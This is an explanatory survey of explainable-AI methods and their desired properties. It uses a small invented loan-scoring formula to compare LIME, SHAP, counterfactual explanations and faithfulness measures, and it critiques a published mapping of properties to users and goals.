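# Which properties an AI explanation needs for which purpose

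## Explanations, their properties and the people who use them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to show people why a machine-learning model gave the output it did. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, parole or a treatment, and many of the models are too large for anyone to read. In response, researchers have developed dozens of explanation methods, which take a trained model, and usually one input, and return information about why the model gave its output. Researchers compare these methods by properties such as whether an explanation is short, quick to compute, or limited to changes that a person can really make. They disagree about which properties a particular use of an explanation needs.

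### A lending model small enough to check by hand

A trained model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. In the usual set-up, which Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) describe in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, each example has several features, such as income and age, and a label, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". The fitted function takes the features of a new case and predicts its label. In a neural network, the function can contain millions of fitted numbers, and a bank clerk could interpret hardly any of them.

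An invented model with three numbers is easier to follow. A bank computes

score = 2 × income + 1 × years in job − 3 × debt

with income and debt in units of 10,000 euros, and approves a loan when the score is 6 or more. One applicant earns 30,000 euros a year, has spent two years in the same job and owes 10,000 euros, or (3, 2, 1) for short. The score is 6 + 2 − 3 = 5, and the bank refuses the loan. Because the formula is in plain view, a reader can check any explanation of this refusal against it. The models that need explaining in practice do not allow that.

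### What explanations look like

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gets those numbers by imitating the model in the neighbourhood of one input. As Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set it out, the method draws sample points z around the input, runs the model f on each, and looks for a simple linear function g that keeps the following sum small:

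Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for the complexity of g

The weight π(z) shrinks with distance from the input, so g only has to match f near that input. The coefficients of g are the explanation. For the loan score, LIME would return roughly 2, 1 and −3, because the score is itself linear.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players. The features are the players and the output is the payout. SHAP compares the output with and without a feature i, does so for every subset S of the other features, and takes a weighted average of the differences:

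φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of features. A model cannot simply run with a feature missing, and a common remedy is to put an average value in its place. Suppose the bank's average applicant is (4, 5, 2), with a score of 7. Then income contributes 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, years in job contribute 1 × (2 − 5) = −3, and debt contributes −3 × (1 − 2) = +3. Together they make −2, which is the gap between the average score of 7 and this applicant's 5. Debt comes out positive, although debt lowers scores, because this applicant owes less than the average. LIME and SHAP thus give quite different numbers for the same refusal, and both sets are correct: LIME's describe how the score would move if a feature changed, SHAP's how the applicant departs from the average.

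A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Had the applicant earned 35,000 euros, the score would have been 6 and the bank would have approved the loan. Verma and colleagues credit the standard formulation to Wachter and colleagues, who in 2017 posed it as a search for an alternative input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output, d measures the distance from the original input x, and a large λ forces the model's output to reach y′. Verma and colleagues point out that such an explanation does not directly answer why the bank refused. It is closer to recourse, meaning advice a person can follow to get a different decision. The advice holds only if the bank still uses the same model when the applicant returns.

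Partial dependence plots describe a model's behaviour over a population. The method sets one feature to the same value for everyone in the data, averages the outputs, and repeats this across a range of values. For the loan model, the plot for income would be a straight line with a slope of 2. Partial dependence plots often appear alongside individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which draw one line per person, and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which adjust the calculation for features that vary together.

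A saliency map shades each pixel of an image by its importance to the classifier, roughly as attribution scores each value in a table of numbers. Verma and colleagues describe a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. A good saliency map of that photograph would be bright over the snow.

### Seven properties and two omissions

Hashemi and colleagues list seven desired properties: plausibility, sparsity, run time, model agnosticism, data manifold closeness, causality and fairness. They take most of the list from work by Verma and colleagues on counterfactual explanations. Several of the properties began as extra terms or constraints in the search for x′, where their meaning is exact. Their meaning is less clear for a heat map, and Hashemi and colleagues set plausibility, sparsity and manifold closeness aside when they discuss LIME and saliency maps.

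An explanation is plausible, in this sense, if it proposes only changes the person can make. A loan applicant can pay off debt but cannot add a year in the job by next week. Formally, the search for the changed input x′ covers only a permitted set of inputs. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) sorts features into three classes: those a person can act on, such as a bank balance; those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score; and those that never change, such as a birthplace.

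An explanation is sparse if it mentions few features. "Raise your income" is sparser than "raise your income and pay off some debt". The usual argument for sparsity is that people can hold only about five to nine pieces of information in mind at once, according to psychological research cited by Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) in *NICE*. They also note that the measure is crude, since advice to earn 200 dollars more and advice to earn 10,000 dollars more are equally sparse.

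Run time is how long the method takes to produce an explanation. An exact SHAP calculation for the loan model needs the output for 8 combinations of present and absent features. With 30 features, it needs more than a billion, so practical versions have to approximate. Brughmans and colleagues give the example of Belgian customs, which processes about 9.5 declarations a second. An officer who checks many suspicious declarations each minute needs explanations quickly.

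A method is model-agnostic if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. If the bank replaced its formula with a neural network, LIME would work as before. Methods that use a model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with each input) or its internal parameters need more access, which a bank may not want to give an outsider.

Manifold closeness means that the inputs an explanation uses or proposes resemble real data. The formula would approve an applicant with no income, no debt and six years in a job, since the score is exactly 6. The bank has probably never seen such an applicant, so a counterfactual that proposed one would be correct about the model but of little use.

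Causality means that the explanation accounts for how changing one feature changes others. The advice to earn 35,000 euros lacks this property because it is based on income rising alone. If the applicant reaches that income by moving to a better-paid job, years in job drop to zero and the score becomes 7 + 0 − 3 = 4, lower than before.

Explanations are fair when they are equally accurate, or equally easy to act on, for different groups of people. If refused applicants from one district score 5 on average and those from another score 2, the typical applicant from the first needs 5,000 euros more income and the typical applicant from the second needs 20,000, with job and debt unchanged. This can happen even when the bank approves the same share of applicants from both districts, which is why Karimi and colleagues treat fair recourse and fair predictions as separate notions. Hashemi and colleagues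 list fairness as a property but don't match it to any goal.

Their list also lacks faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation be true of the model's actual behaviour. If a clerk tells the applicant that the bank refused because of age, the explanation is unfaithful, since the formula does not contain age. Nobody can check an explanation of a large model this directly, so researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the features that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, doubt that any method will be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, and they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. Other researchers treat faithfulness as central. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications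 that propose measures of explanation quality, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and found that 18 directly address faithfulness, which they call fidelity.

The other omission is robustness, which means that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. An applicant who earned 30,100 euros and otherwise matched the first would score 5.02, and it would be odd if the bank gave that person a quite different reason. LIME can do this. Hashemi and colleagues, who mention robustness when they compare methods, cite an experiment by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in which LIME's explanations varied considerably although the model's predictions hardly changed. But some models react sharply to a small change in the input, and a faithful explanation of such a model has to change too.

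### Three meanings of "plausibility"

Researchers use the word "plausibility" for at least three different things, which causes confusion. Hashemi and colleagues use it for changes that a person can make. Karimi and colleagues use it to mean that the proposed input is realistic, and they distinguish this from what a person can do. Their example is a doctoral student from the Middle East who is denied a visa by the United States. Students with similar records who were born elsewhere may well get visas, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is realistic, but the student cannot act on it. Brughmans and colleagues also mean closeness to real data when they call an explanation implausible because it suggests waiting until the age of 140 for a loan.

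In research on language, plausibility usually concerns the audience. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how convincing an explanation is to people, and contrast it with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but is false. The judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, which may be worse than having no explanation. The risk has grown with large language models, which can write fluent reasons for their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes such self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful.

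Dembinsky and colleagues set out to unify the vocabulary, but even their review mixes these meanings. They define plausibility as agreement with human expectations, yet the measures they list under it include one for actionability and one that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that can estimate how much an input resembles the training data. The three meanings need different evidence. A list of what applicants can change shows whether an explanation is actionable, and a comparison with the bank's records shows whether it resembles the data, but only a study with people can show whether it agrees with their expectations.

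Using a separate term for each property avoids confusion. Actionability means that the explanation proposes only changes the person can make. Manifold closeness means resemblance to real data, and convincingness means that the explanation seems reasonable to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues use "actionability" more loosely, for any explanation that helps someone make a better-informed decision or take effective action, which is closer to usefulness in general.

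### Users and goals

Hashemi and colleagues divide the users of explanations into three groups. Stakeholders are the organisations that deploy a model, such as banks, hospitals and employers. Experts include the developers who build models and the doctors or police officers who work with the results. The third group is the people a decision affects, such as patients and loan applicants, who usually know the least about the model and have the most to lose from a misleading explanation.

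These users have seven goals between them, all of which can arise over the same loan model:

- Validation: the bank wants to confirm that the model works as it should.
- Debugging: a developer looks for the cause of a fault, for example a plus sign where debt should have a minus.
- Removing bias: an expert asks whether counting years in the job puts parents who took time off at a disadvantage.
- Changing a decision: the applicant wants the loan.
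- Moral values: the bank wants to be open about how it decides.
- Trust: the bank hopes that customers will rely on its decisions, and customers want to know whether they should.
- Law: the bank has to meet a legal duty. Brughmans and colleagues cite the Fair Credit Reporting Act in the United States, which requires specific reasons for a poor credit score.

Items on the list overlap. Hashemi and colleagues at one point explain moral values as transparency and trust, but elsewhere count trust as a separate goal. Researchers also disagree about what is a goal and what is a property. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) names nine goals, including causality and fairness, and matches each to an audience, such as regulators or managers. It also defines explainability relative to an audience, because whether an explanation makes a model's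 functioning clear depends on who receives it.

Researchers disagree about how the properties relate to the goals. Some see the properties as marks of a good explanation in general. Dembinsky and colleagues word their requirements this way, saying that an explanation should be concise, efficient to compute and true to the model's reasoning, whoever asks for it. Hashemi and colleagues object that researchers proposed some properties, such as sparsity, without enough thought about their purpose, and they offer a table that assigns properties to users and goals. Much of the table rests on argument rather than studies. For example, they list run time under trust while conceding that no clear study connects the two.

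That concession leaves room for the more sceptical view that we shouldn't assume a property matters until someone has shown that it helps people do something. Few studies have tested this. Hashemi and colleagues cite a survey by Keane and colleagues, which found that fewer than 21% of papers on counterfactual methods had tried them on users. In *Position*, a paper for the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues complain that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate them and then discard them. A bank that plans to give every refused applicant a single reason therefore faces the open question of whether the short explanation is better for everyone, better for the applicant but worse for the developer, or not yet known to be better for anyone.

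## The view that every explanation should meet the same standards

Some researchers think the bank can partly decide which properties an explanation needs before knowing who will read it. They want everyone to measure certain properties in the same way, whatever the explanation is for.

### The case for common standards

Faithfulness is the clearest candidate for a standard that every explanation should meet. Suppose the bank attributes its refusals to age, which its formula does not contain. A developer looking for a wrong sign in the formula will look in the wrong place. A refused applicant will give up on a loan that another 5,000 euros of income would have secured, and a regulator will investigate age discrimination that never happened. These people want different things from an explanation, but a false one is useless to all of them. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque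 systems?*, accept that different purposes call for different types of explanation, but they hold that an explanation must reflect the processes behind the prediction to be trustworthy.

They also want every method to pass two robustness checks: it should explain comparable cases consistently, and it should agree with other methods. Agreement alone is not enough for them, because several methods can make the same mistake. Disagreement is not always a fault either, as the LIME and SHAP explanations of the loan refusal showed.

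In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend checking that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on people. People are poor judges of soundness. Someone who sees a saliency map highlight the snow behind a husky may conclude that the method is broken, even though the classifier did rely on the snow. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects further arguments for automated scores. User studies take time and money, other researchers can rarely replicate them, and participants tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations. Small changes to a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, too many for any group of participants to judge.

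Software has made automated scoring routine. Quantus, a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, contains 27 measures for feature attribution, by the count of Dembinsky and colleagues. OpenXAI, by Agarwal and colleagues, includes measures, datasets, trained models and public leaderboards. Researchers can use such tools to test a new method on the same data as competing methods. Without them, researchers often don't test their methods at all. Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of 312 papers introducing an explanation method from 2014 to 2020 offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable.

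### Axioms for dividing the credit

The most exact version of this view starts from axioms. The rule behind SHAP comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a payout meets four conditions. Applied to a model, they are:

- The contributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output.
- Two features that always make the same difference receive the same contribution.
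- A feature that never makes a difference receives zero.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

Nothing in these conditions refers to a reader. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, rests on similar axioms and suits neural networks. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the gradient for each feature i along the way:

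IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the loan model the gradient for income is always 2, so income contributes (3 − 4) × 2 = −2, the same as under SHAP. The inventors of integrated gradients also require implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function must receive the same explanation, even if they are built differently. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) applies the axiomatic approach to counterfactuals.

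Axioms let us prove that a method has a defect, but they do not single out one right answer. Suppose a model computes a² × b, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Shapley's rule gives each feature a half, because the output stays at 0 unless both features change. Integrated gradients gives two thirds to a and one third to b, because it also counts the values between 0 and 1, where the output responds more strongly to a. Both answers add up to 1. The axioms also leave the baseline open. The bank could compare an applicant with the average applicant or with the average successful one, and the contributions would differ. The choice of comparison has to depend on something other than the axioms, such as what the applicant wants to know.

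### The Co-12 list

Nauta and colleagues drew up a broader list, the Co-12, from earlier writing on what makes a good explanation. Six of its properties concern content: correctness (their word for faithfulness), completeness, consistency, continuity (robustness), contrastivity (whether the explanation shows why this outcome occurred rather than another) and covariate complexity (whether it uses concepts that people understand). Compactness, composition and confidence concern presentation. Context, coherence and controllability concern the user, and coherence is close to convincingness.

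Nauta and colleagues match these properties to automated tests. In one test of correctness, researchers apply a method to a model simple enough to read, such as the loan formula, and compare the explanation with the known reasoning. In another, they build artificial data that a model can predict only by reasoning in a particular way, and check whether the explanation shows that reasoning. Nauta and colleagues recommend combining tests to cover as many properties as possible, though most papers that included any measurements covered only one or two. They also hope that developers will build the measures into training, so that a model learns to be both accurate and explainable.

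The list is less universal than it looks. One of its properties, context, means relevance to the user's needs, which nobody can score without knowing the user. Nauta and colleagues exclude run time because it does not directly affect the quality of an explanation, and they leave out fairness and causality as beyond their scope. Dembinsky and colleagues also aim for a general framework, but they include efficiency among their seven requirements. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) sets out requirements for systems that explain themselves and classes a substantial share of those requirements as optional.

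### From expert systems to counterfactuals

Many of these properties are older than the explanation methods researchers now use them to judge. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. Early work on explaining these systems began with what the explanations would be used for. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, lists four uses: finding errors while building the system, assuring users that its reasoning is logical, persuading them to accept unexpected advice, and teaching them.

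Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, list nine requirements, beginning with fidelity. They were concerned that explanatory text written in advance might no longer match the program once someone changed the rules, so they wanted the system to generate explanations from the same knowledge it used to solve problems. They also asked for sensitivity to the user's knowledge and goals. A shorter list by Swartout and Moore in 1993 included fidelity and efficiency. Leake, in *Task-Based Criteria for Judging Explanations*, complained that AI research had neglected how goals influence the way explanations are built.

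Neural networks posed a new problem because they contain no written rules. Researchers tried to extract rules from them, and *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) compared the techniques. Its criteria included algorithmic complexity, a forerunner of run time, and portability, which meant that a technique worked on many kinds of network without special training. This kind of portability was a forerunner of model agnosticism. Moore and Paris had earlier used "portability" to mean that an explanation program could be reused in a new subject area.

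The term "fidelity" also changed meaning. In rule extraction, it measured how often the rules and the network gave the same output. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) used it to judge TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and grows a decision tree to imitate it. But rules can match a model's outputs without reflecting how the model produces them. If older applicants tend to earn more, a rule based on age could reproduce most of the bank's decisions, although the formula ignores age.

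Verma and colleagues brought a similar checklist to counterfactual explanations in 2020. They start from Wachter and colleagues' search for a changed input x′ and add two penalties to the quantity to minimise:

g(x′ − x) + l(x′; X)

The penalty g grows when more features change, which encourages sparsity, and l grows as x′ moves away from the training data X. Their rubric also records whether a method works on any model and whether it can explain new inputs without running a new search. In 2021 they published a short follow-up on why industry had been slow to adopt counterfactual explanations.

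The table shows similar ideas that appear under different names. VXAI is the framework of Dembinsky and colleagues. A dash means the list has no close equivalent.

| Property | Expert systems, 1993 | Rule extraction, 1995 | Counterfactuals, 2020 | Co-12, 2022 | VXAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | fidelity | fidelity | validity | correctness | fidelity |
| Sparsity | – | comprehensibility | sparsity | compactness | parsimony |
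| Run time | efficiency | algorithmic complexity | generation time | – | efficiency |
| Model agnosticism | – | portability | model-agnostic | – | – |
| Robustness | – | – | – | continuity | continuity |

### How the use went missing

Expert-system researchers wrote about users' goals, but later lists of properties often left them out, partly because of how machine-learning researchers work. Once someone has written a property as a penalty in a formula, a computer can minimise the penalty without anyone having to ask who will read the result. The comparison table in Verma and colleagues' review fits this account. Of its 29 methods, 18 encourage sparsity, which takes one extra term, 11 keep the proposed input close to real data, and 10 deal with actionability. Only three respect causal relations, which usually requires a full diagram of how the features affect each other, and such diagrams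 rarely exist. These counts do not prove that researchers chose sparsity for convenience, since they may also have thought it more valuable.

Verma and colleagues had a user in mind, a woman named Alice whose bank refuses her a mortgage. They call a user study the gold standard for testing advice to people like her, but none of the papers they collected included one. Researchers instead measured stand-ins, such as the number of changed features or the distance to the nearest training examples. Hashemi and colleagues adopted most of Verma and colleagues' checklist, applying properties designed for Alice to developers and companies as well.

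Surveys also borrow from each other. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) follows Kulesza and colleagues in defining a faithful explanation as one that is complete and sound. Dembinsky and colleagues list two later reviews, by Zhou and colleagues and by Lopes and colleagues, that both place completeness and soundness under fidelity and share all their other headings. The health-care survey adds that its terms depend on the user, who could be a developer or a clinician, but a survey that copies only the headings can easily lose that caveat. By 2025 the vocabulary had grown to nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications, according to a talk by Timo Speith that Stumpf and colleagues summarised.

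### What researchers test and what practitioners use

Moshkovitz and colleagues measured how far explainability research had drifted from its uses. They gathered 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. On average across six conference editions, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what explainability was supposed to achieve, 56% tested faithfulness, and 11% included a user study.

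The labels are only roughly reliable. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22, which is compatible with a true agreement rate between about 69% and 97%. The survey has 20 questions, so they averaged about one check each, and the error in any single percentage is unknown. About half the papers in the sample mainly concerned models that are interpretable by design, not methods for explaining opaque ones. The sample also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

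Other counts show the same pattern less starkly. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 19% to 20% of relevant papers at two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language. Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed papers themselves, found them in 22% of papers from 2014 to 2020. Fewer than a quarter of those studies, or about one paper in twenty, involved experts in the field where people would use the explanations.

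Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. They received 43 responses and analysed 34, excluding nine people who had used only interpretable models. Eighteen of the 34 said they chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Ten cited rigorous research. Twelve had checked the correctness of their explanations with a quantitative measure and four with a user study, while eight had not checked. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, 26 found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful.

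With 34 respondents, each person's answer shifts a percentage by about three points. About 71% of them worked in academia, so their answers are weak evidence of how banks or hospitals behave. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. They add that, in earlier research, some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

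From both surveys, Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what they should achieve. One objection is that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions kept getting more accurate, and explainability has none. This could be an argument for shared benchmarks, but researchers already have hundreds of measures, and most of the practitioners surveyed used none. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this is because nobody has shown that the measures matter for practical work. Practitioners may also not know about the measures, but the survey did not cover this.

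### One property, many formulas

A common standard needs a common measure, and even faithfulness does not have one. In the loan model, two reasonable measures can conflict badly. A popular test changes one feature at a time and checks whether the effect on the output matches the explanation's numbers. A researcher can either replace this applicant's value with the average applicant's or raise it by one unit.

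| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Score lost when the average value is put in | Score gained when the feature rises by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Years in job | 1 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Debt | −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

With average values, SHAP's numbers correlate perfectly with the effects, and LIME's correlate at −0.94. With one-unit increases, the results are exactly reversed. A benchmark that used only one of these tests would rank one method at the top and the other near the bottom, although both describe the formula correctly.

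Saliency maps face the same difficulty. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe three families of tests. In a randomisation test, researchers scramble the network's fitted numbers and expect the map to change. Some maps barely change, because they mostly trace the edges of objects, which don't depend on what the network has learned. Passing this test is necessary but does not prove that a map is right. In a perturbation test, researchers apply the usual deletion check to the pixels that the map ranks highest. In a retraining test, they remove those pixels from all the training images and train a new network. If the new network does well by using other clues, the map fails, even if it described the original network correctly. A method can therefore pass one test and fail another, and researchers who rely on different tests will disagree about whether it is faithful.

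Defenders of faithfulness can reply that these conflicts concern how to measure it, not whether it matters. Moshkovitz and colleagues make this reply, arguing that in most cases an explanation has to be consistent with the model or with the specific aspect of its behaviour that the explanation is about. On that reading, LIME and SHAP are both faithful in the loan example, and each test fairly assesses only the method whose claim it checks. Defenders who reply this way still require faithfulness but can no longer measure it with a single score, since someone has to decide which aspect of the model matters.

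An explanation can be simplified and still meet the requirement. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats an explanation that omits minor factors as less complete but still faithful, provided that what it includes is true. Schuster and Boge describe the separate decision of how much to leave out as a balance between an explanation's accuracy and its size. They expect a developer fixing a model to want more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction.

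A more radical objection is that explanations need not be true. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) takes its criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose list does not include truth, and notes that some wrong scientific explanations are of high quality. But a superseded scientific theory is usually still useful because many of its predictions are approximately right, whereas the false claim that the bank refuses people for their age would not help anyone predict its next decision.

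Moshkovitz and colleagues make one exception, saying that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI described explanations of this kind at the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues report on. Such explanations set out why an answer is correct, without necessarily retracing how the model reached it. A user who can check the argument does not need to know what happened inside the model. But the facts in the argument still have to be right, or the user may rely on a wrong answer.

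## The view that properties depend on the user and the goal

If someone who only wants to check one answer doesn't need a faithful account of the model, other people may not need other properties. On this view, the bank should find out who wants an explanation, and why, before deciding which properties to look for. Brennen asked 60 stakeholders what they wanted from explainable AI and found that debugging a model, understanding its bias and building trust involved different groups of people. Each group needed its own kind of explanation, which researchers had yet to develop.

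### From a user and a goal to a method

*Who wants what and how* (Hashemi, 2023) cites Brennen's interviews and proposes a mapping to match people with explanations. Its inputs are the user, the goal and the type of data (tables, images or text). Its outputs are the properties the explanation should have, the methods that could produce it, and the form of presentation (visual, verbal or numerical). Hashemi later revised the mapping with Darejeh and Cruz, and they published it in a journal in 2025.

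The mapping starts with what each user can do. Stakeholders such as banks don't know enough about a model to repair it, so Hashemi does not give them the goals of debugging or removing bias. Experts can do both, but they rarely want to change a decision, because the decision is not about them. A doctor who asks what would move a patient from high to low risk of heart disease is asking on the patient's behalf. Patients and loan applicants want to change decisions but cannot validate or debug a model. All three groups share goals related to moral values, trust and law.

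Hashemi then assigns properties to the goals. This table combines both steps as they stood in 2023:

| Goal | Users | Actionability | Model agnosticism | Causality | Manifold closeness | Sparsity | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | stakeholders, experts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Debugging | experts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Removing bias | experts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
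| Changing a decision | non-experts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Moral values | all | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Trust | all | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Law | all | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Three properties, actionability, model agnosticism and causality, apply to every goal. Hashemi calls actionability the most basic, because people are unlikely to trust a system that recommends impossible changes. Model agnosticism saves time, since an expert can validate any kind of model with the same method. Causality matters to applicants because changing one feature changes others. Experts need it too, because they cannot fully validate a model without checking whether it has learned how the features are connected.

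How fast an explanation must be depends on the goal. Validating or debugging a model doesn't have to happen in real time, so Hashemi would accept a slower method that explains the model better, as long as the wait is reasonable. An applicant who wants to change a decision will prefer a fast system.

Whether an explanation should be sparse also depends on the user, because experts can learn from a long one. Hashemi imagines a counterfactual explanation that changes ten features of a heart patient, eight of them about the patient's job, such as working hours and stress. Few patients could follow such advice, but an expert can see from it that the model relies too heavily on working life and too little on diet and body weight. A shorter explanation might have hidden this.

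Manifold closeness can make bias harder to find. Suppose most job applicants in a dataset have a bachelor's degree, and an expert suspects that the model treats applicants with a master's degree unfairly. Explanations that stay close to typical data will mostly concern applicants with a bachelor's degree, so the expert will learn little from them about how the model treats those with a master's.

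Hashemi also matches ten methods to the goals. Three of them highlight the parts of an input that influenced a neural network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces a prediction backwards through the network. Class activation mapping (CAM) and class-enhanced attentive response (CLEAR) show which regions of an image the network used to choose a class. In compact form, the 2023 version reads:

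| Method | Changing a decision | Validation, debugging, removing bias | Moral values, trust, law | Desired properties | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | ✓ | – | ✓ | all six | tables, images, text |
| Saliency maps | – | ✓ | ✓ | model agnosticism, run time | tables, images, text |
| Partial dependence, ICE and ALE plots | – | ✓ | ✓ | causality, model agnosticism, run time, manifold closeness | tables |
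| LIME, SHAP, LRP, CAM | – | ✓ | ✓ | causality, model agnosticism, run time | tables, images, text |
| CLEAR | – | ✓ | ✓ | causality, model agnosticism, run time | tables, images |

Counterfactual explanations are the only method suited to changing a decision, because they specify what to change. LIME shows roughly where the boundary between approval and refusal is, but Hashemi notes that it does not specify which features to change or by how much. A counterfactual explanation reveals little about how the model works as a whole, so Hashemi does not recommend it for validation, debugging or removing bias.

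For the refused loan applicant, the mapping points clearly to a counterfactual explanation with all six properties. It is much less helpful to a developer who wants to debug the same model, because nine of the ten methods qualify for that goal, and all ten qualify for trust. Hashemi explains that the mapping records which methods can serve a goal, and that choosing the best one requires knowing the application, the data, the model and the users.

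### Problems inside the mapping

The properties table lists only three different sets of properties for its seven goals, and sparsity and run time always appear together. A bank could replace the table with one rule that requires every property, but drops sparsity and run time when an expert is examining the model, and also drops manifold closeness when the expert is looking for bias.

The user has little influence on the result. Hashemi writes that sparsity is desirable only when a non-expert is involved, and suggests that doctors may prefer longer explanations than patients do. But the table assigns sparsity by goal, so a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis should get the same short explanation as the patient. The methods table also lists all three user groups as potential users of every method. The 2024 revision improves on this by marking a main user group for each method. It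 also adds advice, for example that SHAP suits people with some knowledge of AI better than novices.

The groups are broad. Hashemi's experts include AI technicians, doctors and police officers, even though few police officers have the technical skill to debug a neural network. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) uses an older division by Mohseni into three groups: AI experts, who design algorithms; data experts, who use them for analysis, decisions or research; and AI novices, who meet AI only in everyday products. The paper reviews 65 user studies and proposes different design goals for the groups. For novices, the goals include responsible use, acceptance and usability, while for data experts they centre on how well the person and the system perform their task. None of the 65 studies targeted AI experts, so the bank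 cannot use them to determine what its developers need.

Other assignments conflict with Hashemi's own reasoning. Hashemi finds no legal requirement that explanations be sparse or quick to compute, but the table lists both properties under law. The ticks may record what the law could usefully require, since Hashemi suggests that lawmakers might add such rules. Hashemi also lists fairness without matching it to any goal, so the mapping gives no guidance on when explanations need to be fair.

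Actionability causes a more serious conflict. Hashemi requires it for every goal, including validation, debugging and removing bias. Counterfactual explanations are the only method in the table with this property, and also the only one Hashemi advises against for those three goals. An expert who follows both tables will therefore look for a property that none of the recommended methods has.

The requirement is doubtful in any case. Hashemi recommends SHAP for checking whether a job applicant's race or gender had a large effect on a rejection. Applicants can't act on such an explanation, but an expert looking for bias needs it. If the bank limited its search to changes that applicants can make, it could miss the discrimination.

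The 2024 revision introduced another error. Hashemi and the two co-authors still describe LIME as less suitable for changing a decision and SHAP as unviable for it, but their revised table lists changing a decision as a goal for both methods and for the seven others that are not counterfactual. The table no longer includes validation, which was in the same position in 2023. Someone probably wrote "system intervention" instead of "system validation" and repeated it down the column.

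A bank that relied on the revised table could mislead its customers. A refused applicant might read SHAP's +3 for debt as advice to take on more debt, which would lower the score.

The list of desired properties for each method also needs to be read with care. Hashemi lists model agnosticism for CAM, but the original form of CAM requires replacing part of the neural network with a different kind of layer, so it needs far more than the model's inputs and outputs. The table can only mean that model agnosticism would be welcome, which could easily mislead a reader looking for a method that already has it.

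These mistakes do not refute the idea that properties depend on goals. Someone could correct the tables and keep the argument about the heart patient, which gives a good reason for treating experts and patients differently. But Hashemi did not test whether people achieve more with the explanations that the mapping recommends.

### Asking people which properties matter

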